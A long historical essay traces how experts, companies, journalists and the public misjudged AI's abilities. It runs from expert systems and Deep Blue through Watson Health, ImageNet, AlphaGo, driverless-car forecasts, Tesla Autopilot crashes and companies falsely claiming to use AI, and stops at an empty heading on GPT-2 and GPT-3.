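An expert system contained only the knowledge its engineers had thought to write down, and it usually could not detect cases its rules did not cover. John McCarthy gave an example in 1984. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient might have died of the diarrhoea. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, but MYCIN had no rules about it. MYCIN's high score on meningitis was therefore no evidence of how well it would do on a related disease.

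Rules affect one another, so as engineers added more of them, XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep working. Doug Lenat, a computer scientist, thought the remedy was to give a machine general knowledge first. He estimated that writing an encyclopedia's worth of it into a program called Cyc would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has some 30 million rules but has not gone on to learn the rest by reading. Haigh suggests that one consistent body of everyday knowledge may have proved impossible to build, which is close to what Hubert Dreyfus had predicted in the 1960s.

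### The Fifth Generation and the forecasts

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers for logical reasoning and software that people could use in ordinary language. In an invited speech at the launch in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the plan and called for international cooperation. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat the project posed.

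In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of wealth, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate the knowledge industry. They warned that without a national effort of its own, the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Feigenbaum had by then co-founded two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which stood to gain from such an effort.

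Companies and governments soon funded large research programmes. Thirteen American corporations pooled research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The defence agency DARPA, formerly ARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle. Britain put $500 million into its Alvey programme, and Europe budgeted $1.5 billion over five years for its ESPRIT programme. Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA, pointed out in 1983 that Simon and Allen Newell had claimed 25 years earlier to be close to achieving nearly everything Japan now proposed.

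The American sponsors misjudged the plan for Japan's Fifth Generation project before any machine existed to test. Garvey points out that the project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products. It ended in 1992. According to a New York Times report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Japan had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and offered the software free to anyone who wanted it, though the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

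Business forecasters were as confident as governments. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis drawing on more than twenty interviews with people from the industry, collects predictions made in 1986 for the size of the AI market in 1990. They ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, from the consultants Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue was around $400 million, so the forecasts were 5 to 30 times too high. The size of the error depends on which products are counted. A standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts the industry at billions of dollars in 1988, but it includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. On that count the lowest forecast looks reasonable.

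The business press was more skeptical than its headlines suggested. Muehlhauser found that a 1982 Fortune article opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, then mostly described how hard it was to build even simple programs. In 1984 the article's writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but said they had no better claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs. Phillips argues that the press created the AI industry and then destroyed it, but also reports that newspapers swung between enthusiasm and warnings almost every year, and that company executives encouraged the enthusiasm because it brought in customers and capital.

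### The warning of 1984

Drew McDermott of Yale, who moderated a panel at the field's 1984 conference, described the danger of a collapse as an "AI winter". In his worst case, which he did not think very likely, DARPA's vehicles would fail to drive, Japan would give up, every start-up would go under and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Writers often credit Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky with warning the conference that a collapse was coming, but Minsky was not on the panel. Minsky and Schank told Fortune that year that expert systems largely used 20-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical because computers were cheaper.

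*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion that was largely about whose beliefs about AI mattered. Schank said that public opinion did not. When he had explained his work to people twenty years earlier, they had asked whether computers couldn't already do that, and he thought people always would. He worried instead about big business. Companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected that when the groups disappointed, the company presidents would complain to senior officials in the Defense Department. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park solely for expert-system firms. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

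John McDermott, who wrote XCON, disagreed. He said that customers usually expected less of a proposed system than he did, and that people whose expectations proved wrong would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would probably continue. Someone from a large corporation said his group of four was already dropping the term "AI" and calling its products "knowledge systems".

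### The collapse in money

The companies that made Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main programming language of AI, were among the first to fail. Lisp Machines Inc. had raised about $40 million from investors by the end of 1985, but its 1984 sales were only $10 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. The price of machines from Symbolics, the market leader, fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Tech Monitor reported that the company lost $18.1 million in one quarter and then laid off 160 people, 17% of its staff.

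Disappointment with AI only partly explains why the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Software firms were also rewriting their programs to run on ordinary computers, which were becoming fast enough to make Lisp machines unnecessary, even if those machines did everything their makers claimed.

Disappointment among the software's customers mattered more. Companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then found they had to hire other scarce specialists to maintain the systems. Carnegie Group, which John McDermott had co-founded, had never made a profit by 1989, though it later recovered by building custom systems. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards faster computers for numerical work. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat.

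Haigh, who doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s, says the real one was the downturn after the expert-system boom, and that it lasted two decades. By 2010, mentions of "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English texts had fallen to less than a third of their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. Word counts and prizes are better measures of the field's reputation than of its work. Haigh adds that teaching and research held up better than use of the label, and that funding in South Korea rose.

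Investors, corporate managers and government agencies lost the most money by overestimating expert systems. The public had little opportunity to lose money on Lisp machines, and there is less evidence about its views. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist on the 1984 panel, had just spent several days discussing AI with a group of lay people, who had exaggerated hopes and fears of computers in general but modest ideas of what a program could do for them. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, reviewed experiments on trust and found no solid evidence that people believed computers more readily than human experts. Some studies found that people believed computers less.

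### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and lost by four points to two. Garvey calls this defeat the lowest point for AI, which seems harsh, because Deep Blue won the opening game and no computer had beaten a reigning champion at tournament speed before. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

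Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions it reached. Suppose the opponent's best reply to move A leaves the computer one pawn ahead. The computer then finds that the first reply it checks to move B leaves it three pawns behind. It can skip the other replies to B, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. At best, this shortcut lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

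Deep Blue combined it with 480 special chess chips. IBM advertised a speed of 200 million positions a second, but the machine's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported an average of about 126 million during the match. At that speed, Deep Blue could look about 12 moves ahead, six for each side, and much further along forcing lines. It scored each position by combining about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, which the team had tuned with help from grandmasters.

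Newsweek had announced the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in an article called "Be Afraid" that he saw signs of something like understanding in the second game. The match could not establish that Deep Blue understood anything, and a one-point margin over six games was too small to establish even that it was the stronger player.

Kasparov may have overrated Deep Blue too. Near the end of the first game, which he won, the program made a pointless move. Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver years later that a bug had made it pick a move at random, but Kasparov's side took the move as a sign that the machine had seen very far ahead. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn, perhaps because he assumed that Deep Blue had already calculated the win.

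IBM, by contrast, said on its website that the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was no. Richard Korf, who studied search methods, objected that looking ahead through possible moves had been a central technique of AI since the 1950s.

### When success costs a machine the name

People in the expert-system industry were familiar with the AI effect. They told Phillips that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded, and her title comes from that remark. By the 1990s and 2000s, millions of people used programs that did things researchers had once worked hard on, but they rarely called those programs intelligent. The AI effect explains this better for some programs than for others.

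Speech recognition fits the definition best. Understanding speech had been one of the great goals of AI, and DARPA funded work on it in the early 1970s, then largely dropped it. The method that succeeded was statistical. The program chose the sequence of words with the highest combined probability, based on how likely the words were in the language and how likely they were to produce the recorded sound. In 1997 people could buy software that took continuous dictation, and most saw it as a typing aid. They had some reason to see it that way, because the original goal was a machine that understood speech, and dictation software only transcribed it.

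Spam filters learned from examples of junk and genuine mail. Suppose "free" appears in 20% of junk messages and 2% of genuine ones, and "meeting" in 1% of junk and 5% of genuine ones. Starting from even odds, "free" multiplies the odds of junk by 10 and "meeting" divides them by 5, so a message with both words is junk by odds of 2 to 1. The programmer Paul Graham reported in 2002 that a filter of this kind missed fewer than 5 junk messages in 1,000 and blocked no genuine ones. Such learning is a standard AI method, yet only about half of Americans recognised spam filtering as a use of AI in a late-2022 Pew Research Center quiz. But few people had ever thought that sorting junk mail took intelligence, so the task did not lose that reputation when software took it over.

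The same is true of web search. Google ranked a page partly by how many other highly ranked pages linked to it. Larry Page, one of its founders, said in 2000 that the ultimate search engine would be artificial intelligence, which implied that the existing one was not.

Hardly anyone called credit scoring AI, even in the 1950s, when lenders were adding up statistical points for income and past debts. In the 1980s, American Express used a rule-based expert system called Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether to approve unusual card purchases, and its makers sold it as AI. The two systems made similar decisions, so the label must have depended more on the method and the sales pitch than on the difficulty of the task.

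Researchers and companies also deliberately stopped using the term "artificial intelligence", as Drew McDermott had foreseen in 1984. The New York Times reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers. The public had little reason to credit AI with successes that their makers were selling as machine learning, pattern recognition or knowledge systems.

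Defenders of machines regard the AI effect as bias. They argue that if chess required intelligence in 1950, it still did in 1997, and that critics changed their criteria because the machine had won. Drew McDermott wrote in the New York Times after the match that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used almost the same comparison to reach the other conclusion. In 1979 he had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might well get bored with the game. By 1996 Deep Blue had convinced him he was wrong. People had chosen chess as a test because strong human players usually think well in other ways too, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter concluded that one could play chess without thinking deeply,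 just as one could fly without flapping wings.

Hofstadter's change of mind was a fair correction, because he had said beforehand what chess was supposed to indicate, and the machine turned out to lack it. The charge of bias is stronger against people who never say what a test is for and reject each one only after a machine passes it, as some did again when a program beat a Go champion in 2016. Correcting the test is also no reason to lower one's estimate of the machine's skill at the task, so someone who decides that chess does not require intelligence should still expect to lose to Deep Blue.

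### Watson

In February 2011 an IBM system called Watson played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against its two most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. For each clue, Watson searched about 200 million pages for possible answers and scored each one in more than a hundred ways, for example by checking whether the dates or the type of answer fitted. It then combined the scores into a confidence estimate, using weights learned from old games, and pressed the buzzer only when the estimate was high enough. It made some strange mistakes, such as answering Toronto instead of Chicago when asked for a US city whose airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle, though it had bet only $947 on that answer.

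The day after the final broadcast, IBM announced that it would apply the technology to health care. Watson was very good at finding short facts in a large amount of text, but a quiz clue has one right answer, which someone has already written down. A cancer patient's records are full of abbreviations and gaps, and specialists disagree about treatment, as the judges of MYCIN had. In 2013 IBM announced that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas would use Watson in a mission to end cancer. The hospital shelved the project after spending about $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit, without having used it to treat patients.

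IBM's main product for hospitals, Watson for Oncology, ranked treatments for each patient. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and the medical news site STAT reported in 2018 that they had used a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one hypothetical case, a man with lung cancer was bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. There was no report of harm to an actual patient.

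The published studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. In Bengaluru, India, it agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. The measure was generous because it counted any treatment that Watson listed as worth considering, and the doctors had reconsidered the cases on which they first disagreed with it. IBM employees co-wrote the study, as did Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN. In a Chinese study, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer, which the researchers attributed to differences between China and the United States in the disease and the available drugs.

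Agreement with doctors does not show that a recommendation is right, and a system that always agreed would add nothing. A 1979 evaluation of MYCIN was a harder test because the outside judges did not know which prescriptions came from a program. STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had published no scientific papers showing how Watson affected doctors and patients, though dozens of hospitals had adopted it. Hospital managers had very little clinical evidence and relied on Watson's famous quiz victory and IBM's advertising.

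IBM had meanwhile spent about $4 billion on companies that held health data, such as insurance claims and medical images. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a reported price of about $1 billion. Most of what IBM sold was the data and software it had bought, and it had already stopped selling the cancer adviser, so the loss is a poor measure of what misjudging Watson cost.

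## 2012 to 2021: deep learning, driverless cars and renewed press attention

While IBM was selling Watson to hospitals, neural networks were improving much faster. These programs descend from the perceptron of 1958 but have many layers of adjustable weights. After each mistake, the training procedure works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly. Researchers call this deep learning, after the number of layers. The idea was decades old by 2012, but it needed fast chips and very large sets of examples. By the end of 2016 developers had announced that machines could match or beat people at recognising images, transcribing telephone calls and playing the board game Go.

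### Images and speech at "human level"

The best-known test of image recognition was the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) give the winning error rates.

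| Year | Winning error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.2% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

The large drop in error rate in 2012 came from AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto. Many histories cite its error rate without extra training images, which was 16.4%.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared GoogLeNet, that year's winner, with two volunteers. One volunteer, who had practised on the categories, got 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of them wrong. The other got 12.0% of 258 photographs wrong, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. On the photographs that both volunteers had labelled, both were wrong in 2.4% of cases, and GoogLeNet was wrong in 4.9%.

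Later comparisons mostly used the volunteer's 5.1% error rate. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a Microsoft paper from February 2015, reported 4.94%, the first published result below it. The margin was too small to show that the machine was more accurate, because the volunteer made only 76 mistakes on 1,500 photographs, and chance alone could have moved the 5.1% by about a percentage point either way. The winning error rate at the end of 2015 was low enough to make the machine's lead over this one volunteer convincing.

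Many of the volunteers' mistakes came from forgetting that a category was on the list or being unable to tell apart some of its 120 kinds of dog. The Microsoft program had trouble with ordinary things and misidentified 49% of the letter openers. Its designers warned in 2015 that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. The 2016 review was less careful and stated that "human level is overcome". The contest used the sort of photograph people post on the web. In 2019 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) photographed household objects at odd angles and in the wrong rooms, and the accuracy of leading programs fell by 40 to 45 percentage points.

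The human figure for speech was just as debatable. In October 2016 another Microsoft team published *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), which tested its program on two sets of recorded telephone calls: Switchboard, between strangers, and CallHome, between friends and relatives. For the human figure, Microsoft sent the recordings through its usual weekly transcription service, in which one person types and a second corrects. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that the transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the program got 5.8% and 11% wrong. The transcripts used as the answer key were also made by people, so some of the errors counted on both sides were probably disagreements about what a caller had said.

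The transcribers were working at normal speed and heard short fragments without the rest of the conversation. The Microsoft paper cites earlier work on a similar test in which extremely careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Whether a machine reached human parity therefore depended on which transcribers it was compared with. IBM researchers paid for more careful transcription and reported that its error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. They concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that parity was within reach for Switchboard's calls between strangers but "a distant dream" for CallHome's family calls. Almost all the training recordings were calls between strangers, which helped the programs on Switchboard but did not prepare them for CallHome.

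Neither test covered the full range of people who might speak to a machine. In 2020 Stanford researchers tested commercial speech recognition systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

### AlphaGo

Most specialists underestimated how soon computers would beat people at Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 30 in chess, and it is hard to tell who is winning until late in the game. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired in 2014 that it would take maybe ten years.

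AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, used two kinds of neural network to avoid searching most lines of play. One was trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games and suggested a few promising moves. The other was trained on games AlphaGo played against itself and estimated the chance of winning from any position. The program followed the suggested moves several steps ahead, used the second network to evaluate the positions it reached, and spent more time on the lines that looked best.

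In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, agreed to play it in March 2016. He said in *Game over?* (2016) that he was confident of winning "at least this time", and he later predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. After the first game he said that he had never thought he would lose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. He lost the match 4–1.

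Lee's judgment of AlphaGo was sensible given its games against Fan, but by March those games were five months old and the program was much stronger. DeepMind later published Elo ratings of 3,144 for the version that played Fan and 3,739 for the one that played Lee. By the Elo formula, a 595-point difference means the newer version would score about 97% against the older one. The ratings come largely from games between programs, but the improvement was clearly large.

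Google DeepMind calls the victory "a decade ahead of its time", which is about right if Coulom's guess represents specialist opinion, though the company has an interest in saying so. It also quotes Lee, who said in response to one unexpected move that AlphaGo was surely creative. The match showed that the program could beat a leading professional under tournament rules, but it could not test whether the program was creative. Even its skill at Go had a weakness, which showed in 2023 when Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another very strong program built on similar lines, with a trick that a good human player would have spotted.

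### What the newspapers printed

Press interest in AI began to grow before any of these results. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and identified over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance and for its attitude to the future of AI, on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also noted specific hopes and fears. Paragraphs rated irrelevant were discarded. The share of articles about AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, three years before AlexNet. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period.

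Some fears grew as well. The share of AI articles that mentioned the loss of human control more than tripled from its 1980s level, though from a small base, with only 231 mentions in the whole period. The count is generous, because a fear was recorded if just one of the three workers who read a paragraph identified it. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted did not express the concern. They found a similar rise in fears about control among Reddit users between 2010 and 2015.

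Optimism is a poor measure of how capable journalists think a machine is, because people can also fear machines they consider very capable. The category closest to ability was the complaint that AI was making too little progress. This complaint peaked in 1988, after the expert-system boom, and then became less common, apart from a small recent rise. The decline suggests that the newspaper was taking AI's abilities more seriously, but it doesn't show whether the newspaper overestimated them.

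Some AI researchers believed that the press was against them and that pictures of the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, were frightening the public. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, used Google software to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018 and found no evidence that coverage was generally negative. Such software can miss a gloomy argument in calm language, but the people who rated New York Times coverage reached a compatible result. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, also found that three newspapers and a cable news network mostly portrayed AI positively.

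Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing from an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines that alarmist media language contributes to unreasonable fear of AI. Both findings could be correct, because headlines are often more dramatic than the articles beneath them, as they were in the coverage of ENIAC in 1946. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) examined 7,840 articles and found liberal-leaning American outlets more averse to AI than conservative ones.

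The sources journalists used probably affected the picture of AI's abilities more than their tone did. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, from the Reuters Institute in Oxford, summarises a study of eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and 33% drew on industry sources, almost twice as many as drew on academics. Reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. According to a companion analysis quoted in the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the coverage led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". The institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that mentions of academics were also concentrated on a few people, with the ten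 most-mentioned scholars in each of Britain and the United States receiving over 70% of the mentions of 150 leading AI researchers.

The British study did not compare the articles with tests of the products, so it does not show how many claims were false. Later evidence suggests that sources affect the tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that coverage of AI in three leading American dailies was cautious overall, but more positive when the only sources discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

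### Promises of driverless cars

Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla, appeared in 12% of the articles in the British study. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years" (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He defined this as driving with a lower chance of an accident than a person has, and expected regulators to need at least another year. Fifteen months earlier he had estimated five or six years. Other carmakers soon announced their own dates.

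| Company | Date of forecast | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Its first robotaxis, in Austin in June 2025, carried an employee in the front passenger seat |
| Ford | August 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | It withdrew from its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Large fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | It opened a service in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped paying for robotaxis in December 2024 |

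Ford intended to sell fully autonomous cars to the public later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). General Motors told investors that each self-driving car might earn several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime (The Star, 2017, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*).

The evidence available at the time did not support these dates. In October 2016 Musk said the foundation was laid for Tesla's cars to be fully autonomous. Fortune (2016) reported his claim and pointed out that the cars could steer, change lanes and park but not drive themselves. GM's test cars still had human backup drivers when the company gave its date, according to The Business Journal (2017), and GM based its forecast on how fast the cars were improving. GM let reporters ride in them that same week, and CGTN's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving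 cars in US in 2019* (2017) says the cars coped with busy streets but had trouble with double-parked cars and traffic cones.

A short calculation shows how little such test drives could prove. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published it in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, and *r* is that death rate per mile, the chance of its covering *n* miles without a death would be:

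chance of no deaths = e^(−*rn*)

To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no more deadly than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That is about three times the average distance that people drive per death. In 2017 GM's subsidiary Cruise drove about 132,000 miles in California, and its test drivers had to take control 105 times, or about once every 1,250 miles. A takeover is not the same as a crash, and a company can also learn a good deal from minor accidents and simulations. But Cruise was still a long way from showing that its cars could match human drivers.

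Musk told Fortune that demonstrations are easy and that the hard part is the billions of rare situations on real roads. A program that handles the common 99% of driving can improve quickly on a test route, which makes the remaining cases look closer to being solved than they are. One such case arose in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in the dark. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The woman supervising the car was watching a video on her phone.

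Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that his company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. Regulators were not the main obstacle. Arizona already allowed cars without drivers, and GM's president, Dan Ammann, had said in 2017 that safety would determine when the drivers could be removed (Vanian, 2017, *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019*).

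The public was less enthusiastic about self-driving cars than the companies were. In a 2018 survey by the American Automobile Association, 73% of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. *An acceptance divergence?*, a study of the European Union, found that negative sentiment was the most common in news about autonomous cars. Executives, investors and some owners of partially automated cars overestimated the technology most.

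### Drivers who trusted Autopilot

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015. It keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road. Engineers classify this as Level 2 on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone to test how the names of driver-assistance systems affected what drivers thought was safe (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver heard two of five product names, chosen at random, with no information about the maker or the system. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure for each of the other four names was 33% or lower, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver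 confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

Respondents heard names chosen at random, so the names must have caused the differences in their answers. Some respondents overestimated what the systems could do, and others underestimated it. Cadillac's Super Cruise allowed hands-off driving on certain highways, but most people who heard its name thought this was unsafe. Few respondents had used any such system, so their answers show what a name suggests to people without that experience.

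Regular users also had mistaken beliefs. In a later IIHS survey of about 600 owners, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The name "Autopilot" cannot be the whole explanation, since the share was higher among Super Cruise users. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) also points to the design of the systems, Cadillac commercials showing drivers clapping along to a song, and differences in the owners' age and sex.

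Investigators linked such beliefs to deaths. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck near Williston, Florida, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had permitted this, according to ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway". Fortune (2019) noted that two years later Tesla had still not replied to the board's recommendations. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine in California in January 2018, according to Consumer Reports.

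The largest body of evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. About half were unsuitable, because the data were missing, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Fourteen people died in these crashes.
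- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten in 19. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also reports that in 82% of 135 incidents the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that there was "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

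These records do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly learned of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record, so nobody had a reliable crash rate. Inattentive people also crash ordinary cars, and a driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds may be bored rather than misinformed. Still, drivers who thought they were in sole control would rarely take that long to react to a visible obstacle, and the pattern appeared in every model Tesla made.

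Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them new software with stronger warnings. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported that federal investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall.

### The driverless cars that arrived

Of the companies that set dates, Google came closest to meeting its own. In 2015 it hoped to commercialise driverless cars by 2020, and in October 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The service grew slowly for several years and then quickly, reaching 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

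Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The article also shows that nearly half of the cars' miles were without a passenger. These empty miles are more a financial problem for the company than a sign of poor driving. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers reported that across 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road.

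The forecasters of 2015 to 2017 were right that the technology could work, but wrong about when, where and for which companies. Two of the three companies in the table gave up before the market grew. Musk forecast cars that could drive in any condition on any road, whereas Waymo still opens its service one area at a time. But the public could hire a driverless taxi in Arizona in 2020, so anyone who dismissed the idea as a fantasy after the missed deadlines of 2019 had underestimated the technology.

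### Companies that only said they used AI

Investors in these years had trouble telling which companies used AI. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures used public material and interviews with executives to examine 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies. It found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40% of them. The firm also found that start-ups with an AI label raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies.

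These two findings do not establish that companies were raising more money by lying about AI, as news reports implied. Outside websites had applied many of the labels without the companies asking. MMC also did not publish a separate funding comparison for the 40%, so some or all of the extra money may have gone to firms that did use AI, which often need more money for specialists and computers. The label may still have helped the others, since investors who could not tell the two kinds of firm apart would have valued them alike.

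American regulators later punished some companies for deceptive claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients since 2019 that it used their data in machine learning to choose investments, when it did not. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases over similar claims, including one against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

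Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for his shopping app, Nate, by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Federal prosecutors charged him in April 2025, alleging that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines had been filling in the forms by hand. Investors could have checked whether the purchases were automated, but they relied on what Saniger told them.

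### GPT-2, GPT-3 and two slogans

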